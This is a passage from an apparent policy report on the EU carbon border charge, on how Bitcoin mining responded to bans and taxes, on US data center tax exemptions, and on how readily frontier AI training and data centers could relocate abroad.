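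Eurofer also puts the fall for the first half of the year at only 5%. Its figures cover a somewhat different set of products, but most of the drop seems to have come after June. The border charge can't easily explain that, because the higher third-quarter price added only about €6 to the bill for a tonne of the dirtier steel. Import quotas are a more likely cause. Haas (2026) reports in *EU steel import quotas under FTA-CSQ and FTA-Others exhausted for several products* that importers had used up several quotas by the middle of the last quarter.

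Flat steel imports from China rose 71% while those from Turkey fell 18%, the opposite of what a carbon charge should encourage. China makes most of its steel in coal-fed blast furnaces, while Turkey makes most of its by melting scrap in electric furnaces, which emits far less. Either the charge had little influence on buyers in 2026, or price differences and quotas outweighed it.

The best early evidence that the charge has an effect dates from before anyone owed anything. The Commission cites a study of Indian steel exporters by Vriz, Cojoianu, Fischer and Taschini, who matched firms' sales to Europe with their emissions. Firms about as clean as the EU average, or cleaner, kept their sales volumes steady and raised their prices by 2% to 3%. High emitters had to accept prices about 9% lower. This suggests that European buyers were already taking the coming charge into account, though the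 study covers only one country during the reporting phase.

Nobody can yet say how many importers will use default values, how far verified emissions will differ from reported ones, or how much money the charge will raise. The most useful test would compare covered goods with similar uncovered ones over several years, as researchers did for the French share tax. The trade data for this comparison exist only for 2026, when quotas and stockpiling also affected trade.

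### Fertilizer and the emergency brake

In the charge's first days, after farm ministers had complained about costs, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said the Commission might consider temporarily removing fertilizer from the scheme if the charge was pushing up food prices. Traders told S&P Global that the uncertainty caused a near-total freeze in fertilizer trading. Buyers did not want to pay a price that included a charge the EU might cancel.

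The Commission did not yet have the power to do this. Article 27a of its December 2025 proposal would let it suspend the charge on any covered good after a severe and unforeseen price shock. EU governments supported the clause in June with tighter conditions, but the Parliament voted on 15 September to delete it, according to SMM's *European Parliament Votes to Delete Proposed CBAM Article 27a*.

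Copa-Cogeca, the European farm lobby, called the vote a deep disappointment. It argues that fertilizer is the largest single cost on many arable farms and that farmers can't automatically pass higher costs on to crop buyers, according to *Újabb pofon a gazdáknak* (2026) in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság. The theory supports their complaint. The charge protects European fertilizer makers by raising the price of fertilizer, but European wheat growers then compete with foreign growers who pay less for it, because grain carries no charge at the border.

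On 1 December 2026 negotiators for the governments and the Parliament agreed to bring the clause back in a narrower form. Silva (2026), in *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*, quotes Nick Ogilvie of the consultancy CarbonChain as saying that the price must stay 62% above its five-year average for six months before a suspension, which can last at most one year in ten. The legal text is not out yet, and both institutions still have to adopt the deal.

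A suspension would help farmers in a bad year, but fertilizer makers would still pay a carbon price while competing with imports that don't. A narrow trigger limits that risk. It may also prevent another freeze like January's, since traders can now estimate how likely a suspension is.

### Clean steel for Europe, dirty steel for everyone else

A foreign producer can reduce the border charge on its exports without reducing its emissions. Suppose a company makes 10 million tonnes of steel a year, 1 million in a clean plant that emits 0.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel and 9 million in plants that emit 2.2. It sells 1 million tonnes to Europe. If Europe gets the same mix as other buyers, making that steel emits 2.03 million tonnes of CO2. If the company sends Europe only steel from its clean plant, that falls to 0.5 million. The emissions attributed to Europe's imports fall by 75%, but the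 company still emits 20.3 million tonnes in total.

The industry calls this resource shuffling. It weakens the border charge as a protection, because European mills lose orders to clean foreign steel while dirty steel replaces it in other markets. It also makes the early results hard to interpret. The Commission says the charge has started to reduce the emissions embedded in imports, and the Indian study found that cleaner exporters did better. Both results are to be expected whether foreign industry is getting cleaner or only changing which customers get the clean steel.

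Shuffling can continue only until every clean plant is selling to Europe. Any further sales there must come from dirtier plants, and this limit comes sooner where clean output is scarce. If clean steel earns a higher price in the meantime, as it did in India, companies have an incentive to build more clean plants. That incentive is weaker when existing clean capacity is large relative to what Europe buys. It is close to zero for a large exporter with one clean plant in ten that makes a tenth of its sales to Europe.

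The EU could prevent shuffling between plants by charging every producer in a country the same average rate, but that would remove the incentive to be clean that the charge is supposed to create. The EU has chosen to reward individual plants, so shuffling becomes easier as more importers report actual emissions.

Scrap offers a similar opportunity. Remelted factory offcuts can enter Europe with low declared emissions, even though making the original metal may have emitted a lot. The Commission has proposed to close this loophole for steel and aluminum.

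The December deal gives the Commission more power to trace goods and act against "harmful resource shuffling", but selling the cleanest steel to the customer who will pay most for it is ordinary business. The Parliament had wanted enforcement to focus on arrangements firms make purely to avoid the charge and to leave normal commercial decisions alone, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament pushes for stricter carbon rules, new fund to shield exporters*. Most shuffling would probably remain legal under that definition.

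### Goods further down the chain

A charge on steel but not on screws gives importers a reason to buy screws instead of steel. A European screw maker pays more for its steel, whether European or imported, while its foreign rival does not. The December deal extends the charge to 417 more kinds of product from January 2028. The Commission originally proposed 180.

According to SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension*, the Commission chose products for which carbon costs are at least 5% of total cost, imports are at least 10% of the EU market, and production emits at least 150,000 tonnes of CO2. On average the selected goods are almost 80% steel and aluminum. The value of imports under the charge would rise from €111 billion to €265 billion. From July 2028 the charge will also apply to online sales of any size, because foreign sellers could otherwise avoid it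 by splitting large orders into small parcels.

Extending the charge one step down the supply chain moves the problem to the next step, but the problem is smaller there because the charge is a smaller share of the product's price. A screw is nearly all steel. A car that sells for €25,000 may contain a tonne of steel, and even the full 2034 charge of €166 on that steel would be 0.7% of the car's price. The 5% rule is therefore a reasonable place to stop extending the charge.

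Covering more products reduces the problem but makes the charge more complex. Makers of cars, car parts, farm machinery and municipal vehicles asked for a gradual introduction, because a product with many parts needs emissions data from many suppliers. Where data are missing, importers would have to use default values, which may overstate the real emissions. These industries also buy many of the affected products and want to keep them cheap, but their concern about data is fair. Even for raw materials, importers took about two years to collect decent figures.

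### European exports

Under the theory, exporters should get a refund, but the EU doesn't give one. As free permits disappear, a European steelmaker will pay the full carbon price on steel it sells in Turkey or the United States, where its rivals may pay none. At the benchmark and the first-quarter price, losing the permits will cost about €103 per tonne of steel by 2034, roughly 10% of the average price of the EU's flat steel exports.

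So far they cost less than €3. EU exports of flat and long steel fell 16.9% in the first nine months of 2026, according to SteelOrbis' *EU flats and longs exports down 16.9 percent in January-September 2026*, but a cost that small cannot have caused much of the drop. Flat steel sales to the United States, which has high steel tariffs of its own, fell by more than half.

The Commission has proposed a temporary fund for exposed producers that invest in cleaner production. It would pay out a quarter of the border charge's revenue in 2028 and 2029, for goods made in 2026 and 2027. The Parliament wants the fund to start a year earlier and to include fertilizer makers and firms that buy the covered goods. Refunding permit costs on exports would be simpler and closer to the theory, but World Trade Organization rules forbid export subsidies, and it is unclear whether such a refund would count as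 one.

### Trade law and poorer exporters

WTO rules require a country to treat imports no worse than similar domestic goods and to treat all members' goods alike. Russia opened a complaint against the EU charge in May 2025, and India and China have also objected. The EU can reply that importers pay only what a European producer would pay, with credit for free permits and for foreign carbon prices. It can also rely on an exception for conserving natural resources, which applies only if the measure is not disguised protection. Suspending the charge for some goods, or delaying the end of free permits without adjusting the charge to match, would weaken that defense.

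A ruling may never settle the matter, because the WTO's appeal body has not had enough judges to hear cases since the end of 2019. A government that loses at the first stage can therefore usually block the result by appealing.

The charge hardly matters for most of the world's poorest countries, because they sell Europe very little of what it covers. Such exports were worth 0.03% of GDP in Cambodia and 0.02% in Zambia in 2024. Mozambique is the exception, at 5.5% of GDP, almost all of it aluminum from a single company. Some of the EU's neighbors are also exposed, including North Macedonia, where the figure was 4.1%.

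The Commission's own model predicts that the charge will reduce the combined GDP of the least developed countries by less than 0.01% by 2035, with losses of about 0.01% in Ukraine, Algeria and Tunisia, and small gains in Morocco and Jordan. These figures cover the whole policy, including the end of free permits, which raises European producers' costs and so helps their foreign competitors. Exporters would lose more from the charge alone. A loss too small to see in a country's GDP can also be serious for a town with one smelter.

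The Commission used a separate calculation for Mozambique because the model measures emissions per dollar of output, which makes a producer of cheap raw metal look dirtier than it is. Producing a tonne of aluminum in Mozambique emits only 4% more than the EU average, so its producer should pay little more than a European smelter does. The charge is higher for raw aluminum from dirtier sources. SMM's *Q3 CBAM certificate price rises to EUR82.32 as aluminium costs increase* puts it at about €157 a tonne for Chinese metal when the importer uses default values.

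Exempting poor countries would be a simple remedy, but it would give producers elsewhere a reason to route goods through those countries or build plants there. Sending the revenue to poor countries would avoid this. The Parliament has suggested putting money left over from the exporters' fund into climate finance for developing countries, which would be a small step in that direction.

### Britain's version

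Britain plans to start its own charge on 1 January 2027, on imports of iron and steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizer and hydrogen. Importers will pay a tax rather than buy certificates, at a rate that follows the British permit price and is adjusted for free permits. The threshold is £50,000 of covered goods a year, whereas the EU sets its threshold by weight.

About a quarter of the EU's exports of flat and long steel went to Britain in the first nine months of 2026, so the British charge will matter to European mills. They should get credit for the carbon price they have paid at home, so those with lower emissions may owe little. In May 2025 Britain and the EU agreed to work toward linking their carbon markets, which could let them exempt each other's goods. The Commission's report lists Australia, Canada, Taiwan, Brazil and Turkey among the other places that are considering or introducing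 border measures. Each new border charge that credits carbon prices paid elsewhere makes the missing export refund matter less and leaves foreign producers one fewer market for their dirtiest steel.

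## How fast has computing moved when governments banned or taxed it?

No tax on AI training has run long enough to study, but governments have banned and taxed Bitcoin mining, which also fills warehouses with specialized machines. These machines guess numbers at high speed, and the first miner to find a number that fits the network's rules adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public record and collects new bitcoin and fees. A miner's income therefore depends on its share of the world's guessing power, called the hashrate.

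### China's ban

In May 2021 the Chinese government announced a ban on Bitcoin mining, which China hosted more of than any other country. Chinese miners switched off almost at once, and world hashrate fell 38% in June. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), hashrate reached its lowest point on 27 June and was almost back to its old level by 21 December, about six months later. It set a new record in February 2022.

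The table gives each country's share of world hashrate, in percent. The first three columns are Cambridge estimates. The last comes from a different data set, which Philpot compiled for a company that sells services to miners (*Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, 2026).

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| United States | 17 | 35 | 38 | 37 |
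| Kazakhstan | 8 | 18 | 13 | 2 |
| Russia | 7 | 11 | 5 | 17 |

China's mining dropping out of the world total explains most of the rise in the American share by August. If China's 46% had vanished and no machine had moved, the American share would still have risen from 17% to 31%. China's share was also falling before the ban. In *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (2021), Michel Rauchs, who ran the Cambridge project, put it at 75.5% in September 2019.

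Some machines certainly did move abroad. Trucks carried some over the border into Kazakhstan, where mining companies received many calls from Chinese owners looking for space, according to *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023). Others crossed the Pacific, mainly to the United States but also to Canada and South America. Many Chinese miners had already been moving their machines each year from Xinjiang, which runs mainly on coal, to Sichuan for the rainy season, when hydropower there is cheap. In 2020 Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61% within one season.

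Much of the mining probably never left, however. China's reported share of world hashrate rose to 22% in September 2021, after two months at zero. The Cambridge researchers doubted that anyone could build that much hidden capacity in a month. They thought it more likely that many miners had kept running on off-grid power at small, scattered sites and had used proxy servers to appear to be abroad. Ireland and Germany together had 9% of reported world hashrate in August 2021, but *Geographic shift* (Rauchs 2021) found little or no evidence of real growth in mining there.

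Cambridge's figures imply that world hashrate rose from about 121 exahashes (billion billion guesses) a second in August to 188 in January. China's return from zero to about 40 accounts for more than half of that growth, and the United States for most of the rest. Either Chinese miners restarted or they had been running all along under foreign addresses. In both cases, mining moved abroad more slowly than the world recovery suggests. If the January figures are right, China kept a little under half of its earlier share. The estimates are rough because they rest on pools (groups of miners who combine their machines) that had only about 37% of world hashrate.

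China was still the third-largest Bitcoin mining country in 2026, five years after it banned mining. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put its share of global hashrate at 14.1% in late 2025. That share has since slipped, which Philpot attributes to enforcement in Xinjiang.

### Why the world total came back

By January 2022 world hashrate was about where it had been before the ban, so a simple before-and-after comparison gives a leakage rate near 100%. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) explains why. The network pays out the same number of new coins however many machines are running. Suppose it pays 900 bitcoin a day, and a company in Texas with 1% of the world's machines earns 9. If a ban elsewhere switches off 40% of the world's machines, the company's share rises to 1.67% and it earns 15 a day with the same electricity bill. Higher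 earnings attract more machines until the extra profit is gone. A ban in one country can therefore lower the world total permanently only if it also lowers the price of bitcoin.

Hashrate follows that price closely, so the comparison can't show what would have happened in 2021 without the ban. But the mechanism makes it plausible that leakage was close to 100%, far above anything researchers have found for carbon prices. The ban may even have raised total emissions. The Cambridge researchers cite a study which found that it increased Bitcoin's environmental damage. This fits the geography, since Sichuan's miners had used hydropower and Kazakhstan got 68% of its electricity from coal in 2021.

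### Kazakhstan's levy on electricity

Kazakhstan is a closer parallel to a levy on compute, because its government taxed miners by the kilowatt-hour instead of banning them. Miners had come for cheap power, whose price the government capped at two to three US cents per kilowatt-hour. Their electricity use rose from 500 megawatts in January 2021 to 1,500 in October, according to Mellerud's *Bitcoin Mining Around the World*. Blackouts began that summer, and from September the grid operator rationed miners' supply.

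Kazakhstan's levy on digital mining began on 1 January 2022 at 1 tenge, about 0.23 cents, per kilowatt-hour (PwC's *A tax on digital mining has been introduced in Kazakhstan*). It raised the price of power by about a tenth. A later law taxed cheap electricity much more heavily. ForkLog's *Kazakhstan's president signs law setting mining tax rates* lists rates that rise to 10 tenge as the price of power falls. Mellerud, writing in 2023, describes a tax that raises the price of grid power to at least 25 tenge (5.5 cents), and a flat 10 tenge for miners who buy directly from fossil-fuel plants. In both accounts, miners who use renewable power pay 1 tenge.

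A miner buying off-grid power at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour would pay 5.2 cents after the 10-tenge levy. Electricity is over 80% of miners' cash operating costs, and the median miner pays about 4.5 cents, according to the Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*. The levy would therefore raise this miner's running costs by more than half and move its power price from below the median to above it. Mellerud points out that miners could pay less across the border in Russia.

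By May 2023 Kazakh mining had fallen to 400 megawatts. The levy can't have caused most of that fall, because power rationing came first. Miners who lost their grid supply had to import Russian power at 7 to 9 cents, and many went bankrupt. The head of the Kazakh miners' association, who was lobbying against the tax, claimed that legal miners had moved about 30% of their equipment out of the country. He blamed both the power shortage and an expected tax of 10 tenge (DigitalMoneyBox's *Miners Have Moved 30% of Their Equipment Out of Kazakhstan*). Nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

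Licensed miners paid only about 35 billion tenge in taxes from 2023 to May 2026, or some $77 million at the 2023 exchange rate, mostly as VAT on imported machines (Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Collected 35 Billion Tenge From Legal Crypto Miners*). But Kazakhstan's government wanted less mining because of blackouts, and mining did fall. The government has since loosened the rules. Since August 2026 miners have been able to apply for the right to buy electricity directly from producers, and Philpot reports a new decree with tax exemptions.

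### What American tax exemptions change

Data centers are much larger and more expensive than mining sheds, and the best record of how they respond to tax comes from the United States. State sales tax adds several percent to the price of servers. By 2024, 34 states had exempted data centers and four had no sales tax, according to JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia*, an audit by the Virginia legislature's research staff. The Tax Foundation argues that the exemptions are not special favors, because a sales tax should fall only on final consumers. Either way, a state that drops its exemption while its neighbors keep theirs has imposed a unilateral tax.

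JLARC calculates that Virginia's exemption saves $9 million to $15.5 million on a data center that costs $250 million to $325 million to build and equip, or about 4% to 5%. Companies told JLARC that the exemption was a key consideration, and JLARC concluded that it "likely affects" where they build but that nobody can measure its weight precisely. George Mason University's *Data Center Academic Report* (2022) cites industry experts who believed many developers would stop considering Virginia without the exemption. Companies that save hundreds of millions of dollars from the exemption have a motive to say this.

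Estimates that don't rely on company statements vary widely. A 2018 study by the Upjohn Institute, an employment research center in Michigan, found that 75% to 98% of firms of all kinds that received state or local incentives would have made the same choice without them (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026)). In 2022, University of Georgia researchers credited Georgia's exemption with 90% of the state's data center activity, according to the Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *Weighing the costs and benefits of data centers in Georgia*. In December 2025, they estimated that 70% of data center construction would have happened anyway and credited the exemption with the other 30% (WABE's *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*).

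The exemption itself can hardly have lost two-thirds of its power in three years. The rush to build AI capacity did make developers less choosy, but a gap that wide mostly shows how much such estimates depend on their assumptions. State auditors also had to correct the 2025 report within weeks because it had greatly overstated the economic payback (WABE's *Revised audit reveals Georgia data centers' economic impact massively overstated*).

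Even 30% would be a large response to savings of a few percent of cost. Georgia gave up $474 million in a year. At 30%, if the savings were spread evenly, about $332 million of that went to projects that would have come anyway.

Two comparisons in the JLARC audit help to weigh tax against other factors. Among the main American data center markets, only California and northern New Jersey lack an exemption, and both are small for places next to Silicon Valley and New York. This suggests that tax matters, though land and power are also expensive there. But when Virginia made its exemption easier to get in economically distressed areas in 2020, cutting the required investment from $150 million to $75 million and the required jobs from 50 to 10, very few data centers used it. Many of those areas lack the high-voltage lines and large flat sites that a modern campus needs, and they are too far from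 customers for cloud services.

A tax exemption seems to have little effect where the infrastructure is missing, but perhaps a good deal of effect when places that both have it are competing. Northern Virginia's lead began with government computing and an early internet exchange. Its dense fiber network, cheap power and available land then attracted more data centers, which benefited from being near one another. The region had 13% of the world's data center capacity in 2024. A state trying to copy that growth with a tax break would be starting decades late, but Ohio or Georgia can compete for the next data center campus.

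### Virginia's 2026 dispute

The cost of Virginia's exemption grew to $1.9 billion in the 2025 budget year, and in 2026 the state Senate voted to end it from 2027. The House of Delegates wanted to keep it until 2035 with clean energy conditions, and Governor Abigail Spanberger said ending it would break a promise to the industry. The Senate then offered to keep the exemption and instead charge a fee on data centers' diesel generators (Bloomberg Law, *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse*, 2026). An electrical workers' union objected that the fee could do as much harm as repeal.

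Just before Virginia's budget deadline, the two sides agreed to tax the electricity data centers use at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour and keep the exemption. The tax lasts two years, and the state will return any revenue above $600 million a year, according to *Virginia's Data Center Tax Debate* (2026) by The Commonwealth Institute, an advocacy group that wants data centers to pay more.

A data center that draws 100 megawatts all year will owe about $9.6 million. The tax reaches its industry-wide cap at about 6,200 megawatts of constant use, roughly a quarter more than Virginia's data centers needed in 2024, and growth beyond that point brings the state no extra revenue. Developers plan as far as 20 years ahead, according to George Mason University, so a two-year tax gives them little reason to go elsewhere. Continued construction at the same pace until 2028 therefore won't show that a permanent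 tax would be harmless.

Cardinal News (2026), a Virginia news site, argued that the only sure test was to end the exemption and see whether data centers stayed and kept coming. Those two outcomes would show up years apart. Suppose a $300 million data center has about $200 million of equipment, which its owner replaces every five years. A 6.5% sales tax would add $13 million to each replacement. A new building in another state might cost $60 million, so the owner would stay and pay the tax, even over three rounds of replacement. As with the factories under a carbon price, any loss would appear later, when companies did not build new campuses in Virginia.

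Repealing an exemption could also do more damage than never offering one. According to the State of Georgia's evaluation, withdrawing an incentive can signal a hostile business climate to firms planning to expand.

### Where projects went after local bans

Many American communities have stopped approving data centers. The number of moratoria had passed 500 by late 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers*, although voters defeated the data center measures on the ballot in that year's midterm elections. Nobody appears to have tracked where the blocked projects went. The number of moratoria is also hard to interpret, because a town can pass one when no developer has applied to build there.

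The closest evidence is older and comes from Virginia. As land ran short and local rules tightened in Northern Virginia, developers moved into counties farther south along I-95. By September 2024, seven localities without any data centers had approved campuses or had applications pending. Developers had moved only an hour or two away by car, and most new building in the established markets was still in Loudoun and Prince William, the two largest data center counties. Part of the shift also came from Amazon's deal to invest $35 billion in new Virginia locations.

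Developers who are turned away can probably find another American site, since other places still want them. *Through 300+ Bills, US Lawmakers Juggle Data Center Priorities* (Bernard, 2025) reviews more than 300 state and federal bills, including 131 that increased incentives for data centers and 160 that cut those incentives or dealt with harms such as higher electricity bills.

### How far mining resembles AI training

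Mining and AI training share some freedom to choose a location, because neither needs customers nearby or many workers once it is running. JLARC notes that a data center training a large language model can sit far from established markets because delays in sending data do not matter. A typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time staff, or one per 5,000 square feet, while some distribution centers have one per 650. Mining and AI training therefore have only a weak tie to a skilled workforce, the kind of tie that keeps Swiss watchmakers at home.

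A mining machine fits in a truck and works almost anywhere with power, so many small owners could leave China in one summer. An ordinary data center building takes 12 to 18 months to build, with about 1,500 workers on site at the peak, and a whole campus can take five years or more. Some planned campuses will draw over 1,000 megawatts, more than Virginia's largest nuclear reactor produces. Miners can also cope with interrupted power, and some in Kazakhstan kept running on nights and weekends. An executive quoted by Philpot says the AI data centers that are replacing mines can't yet power down at short notice.

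Large training sites are also harder to hide. Chinese miners kept operating in secret by spreading their machines over small sites, which a campus that uses as much power as a city could not do. A tax on large training sites should therefore drive less activity into hiding than China's ban did.

AI also lacks Bitcoin's fixed reward, which leaves a larger share for everyone else when one country drops out. Rival companies might win customers from a developer that pays a levy, but they would not necessarily replace all the lost training, whereas the Bitcoin network replaces nearly all lost mining. For both reasons, six months and a leakage rate near 100% are better treated as extremes than as forecasts for AI.

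Mining sites are switching to AI work. Listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion of contracts for AI and similar computing, and some expect to earn most of their 2026 revenue that way. The computers are the part of a data center that can move, and when mining became unprofitable, many owners kept the land and the grid connection and replaced the machines with more valuable ones.

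## How easily could frontier AI training move to another country?

A company that trains frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, could move in four ways. It could resume a training run on computers abroad, build its next data center there, ship out chips it has already installed, or move the company itself. Bitcoin miners used the third method when they left China, loading their machines onto trucks.

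| What moves | How long it takes | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | Hours to days, if enough chips are free abroad | Few large clusters outside the United States |
| A new data center | About 18 months to three years | Power, construction, export licenses for chips |
| Installed chips | Weeks to ship, once a building is ready for them | Export rules, lost working time |
| The company | Unknown, because no frontier developer has tried | The American government could probably block it |

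### Where the compute is now

About 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China and about 18% in all other countries combined, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI. Epoch based the estimate on customs records and chip production data. The American share of new supply was 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's figures.

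The three largest AI data centers are in the United States too. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts in November. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee follows at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The data center figures cover only the computing hardware, and cooling and other equipment can add another 20% to 40%. Epoch bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and says they are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

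The next table lists the five largest sites that Epoch expects developers to finish by 2028, with the main Gulf project for comparison.

| Site | Planned power (MW) | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | 2,263 | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon, Indiana | 1,925 | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate, New Mexico | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,632 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,531 | 2027 |
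| OpenAI Stargate, United Arab Emirates | 1,000 | 2028 |

Europe and China have far less AI computing power than the United States. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that China will have about 15% of world compute in 2031, Europe 5% and other countries outside the United States 11%, which would leave the United States with 69%.

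A government can have power over an activity because it takes place in the country or because the firm doing it is based there. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes countries where a firm has its headquarters from countries where it operates. Swiss companies hold nine of the positions it identifies in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four activities, while Vietnamese firms hold one position. The United States has both kinds of power over frontier AI. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A developer could move its training abroad and still be subject to US rules because its headquarters remained in the United States.

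### Moving a training run

A training run is a long calculation that adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. Developers regularly save a run's state so that they can resume it after a machine fails, and they can resume it on different machines. If the saved copy takes up 20 terabytes, a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second would send it across an ocean in about four and a half hours.

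Finding somewhere to resume the run is harder. American frontier developers have already committed most of their training compute through 2027 in long-term deals with Microsoft, Google, Amazon and others, according to AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf states. A developer that moved a run elsewhere might still owe money for the capacity it left. It could rent from someone else, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to the top developers. But most of that compute is in the United States, and a provider abroad would need a large block of suitable chips free at the right time.

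Delays in sending data don't matter for training, as Virginia's auditors noted. A training run has no users until it ends. Delays often matter for inference, or running a trained model, because a person may be waiting for the reply. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a round trip between New York and Abu Dhabi, about 11,000 kilometers apart, takes at least 0.11 seconds. In a spoken conversation with an AI system, that delay would recur at every turn. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) draws the same distinction and adds that inference near users also reduces long-distance network traffic.

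The distinction is weaker for some kinds of inference, because a delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters to someone whose AI agent will work for an hour. Some governments also want inference at home in case they lose access to it abroad. Leicht, in *Datacenter Delusions*, points out that a country can store oil or gas against an interruption but can't store the output of AI models, so losing access would hurt at once. He also notes that building and energy cost more in many advanced economies than in the Gulf. A government worried about losing access might pay extra for local inference, but it has less reason to do so for training.

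It is unclear how much compute will go to training in future. Brookings cites the International Energy Agency's view that AI's energy use has shifted decisively toward inference, but also an earlier report by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI that found the trend unclear. Developers also use a lot of inference for research, and like training, this doesn't need to be close to customers.

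A developer may not need one enormous site abroad, because it can divide a training run between data centers if the link between them is fast enough. In the standard method, each group of chips works on different data, and after every step the groups combine their corrections to the model's weights. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and two sites must each send the other 2 terabytes of corrections per step. On a link that carries 10 terabits a second, this takes 1.6 seconds, which is tolerable if a step takes 20 seconds. At 100 gigabits a second it takes 160 seconds, and the chips would be idle most of the time. Distance adds only about a tenth of a second, even between continents, so the main constraint is the link's capacity.

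Developers can save network capacity by compressing the corrections that sites exchange or combining them less often. The sites' copies of the model then drift apart between exchanges, and the run may need more computing to reach the same quality. Some newer training, such as reinforcement learning, is easier to divide among sites. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the scores. Distant sites can run the attempts, which are a form of inference, and send back mostly text and scores.

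Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models on chips in several data centers, according to its 2023 technical report. Developers publish little about how far apart such sites are, so it is hard to say how widely anyone could spread a frontier training run today. Splitting a run among sites in one region, linked by dedicated cables, seems practical. Splitting it evenly across an ocean would require a lot of expensive cable capacity, and there is little public evidence that this works at the largest scale.

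Power shortages give developers a reason to get better at training across several sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer will need 9 gigawatts by 2030, four times the power of the largest site in the table above. If developers can't find 9 gigawatts in one place, they will have to link sites, some of which could be abroad.

### Building the next data center abroad

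In the first section's arithmetic, a company that hasn't yet built its plant can choose a foreign site at almost no extra cost. For data centers, this is true only if the foreign site is ready as soon as the domestic one. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of data centers in different countries and concluded that speed matters more than electricity prices or tax breaks. They estimate that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its total value.

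Doubling the price of electricity would cost the same data center less than the year's delay would. Losing typical state tax incentives would cost about $300 million, or about 60% as much as the delay. If each month of delay costs about the same, a developer would wait only about seven months for a foreign site to avoid losing the incentives. This fits experience in the United States, where tax breaks seem to matter mainly when developers are choosing between places that both have the necessary power lines.

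The model ranks the United Arab Emirates and the United States highest, because large projects open fastest there, and Germany lowest. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If India sped up by a year, it would move from fifth to second. Timing affects the ranking this much because computing equipment makes up most of the capital cost and has about the same price everywhere, so differences in land and labor costs have little effect. A levy on that equipment could affect the choice of country more than land or labor costs do, because it would apply to the largest cost. However, the model covers a data center that earns revenue from customers, and a one-year delay may matter even more to a developer in a hurry to finish its next AI model.

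The largest American sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI's project in Abu Dhabi is the best test of whether a site abroad can be built as quickly. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia to build AI data centers, and The Times of Israel reported plans for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, including 1 gigawatt for OpenAI's first phase. The state-backed Emirati company G42 is building the project with OpenAI, Oracle and other foreign partners.

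Builders began clearing land for Stargate UAE in June 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed no working capacity in November 2026 but projected 200 megawatts in December and the full gigawatt in January 2028, at a capital cost of about $38 billion. On that schedule, the first buildings would take about 18 months and the whole phase two and a half years, which is not much slower than in the United States. But the projection relies on a satellite image from November 2025, and a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, is more than a year late.

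Limits on chip purchases could delay the project before construction does. Under reported agreements, G42, Oracle or both can buy about 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Epoch expects the first 200 megawatts to hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip used as a unit of computing power. That is probably about 100,000 of the newer chips planned for the site, or a full year's allowance. At the same power per chip, 1 gigawatt would need 500,000 chips, or five years' allowance. Later chips draw more power each, so fewer would fill the site, but the US government would probably still have to raise the limit for the project to finish in 2028.

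The main reason to build in the Gulf is electricity. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that permitting limits and grid bottlenecks are pushing American computing abroad, and that the Gulf states offer plenty of cheap energy. They also have sovereign wealth funds that invest in AI companies. In the United States, connecting to the grid can take years in some areas, and local opposition is growing, as the moratoria described earlier show. Some developers avoid the wait by building their own power plants next to their data centers, though they then compete for a limited supply of gas turbines.

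Cheap Gulf power may not last. The Saudi state can absorb the gap between the official price and the cost of generation when volumes are small, but AGSI finds that it might have to pass some of that gap on to data centers if they rose from 1% of national energy demand to 11%. AGSI also doubts that Saudi Arabia can find enough customers, given how much compute the American developers have already booked elsewhere.

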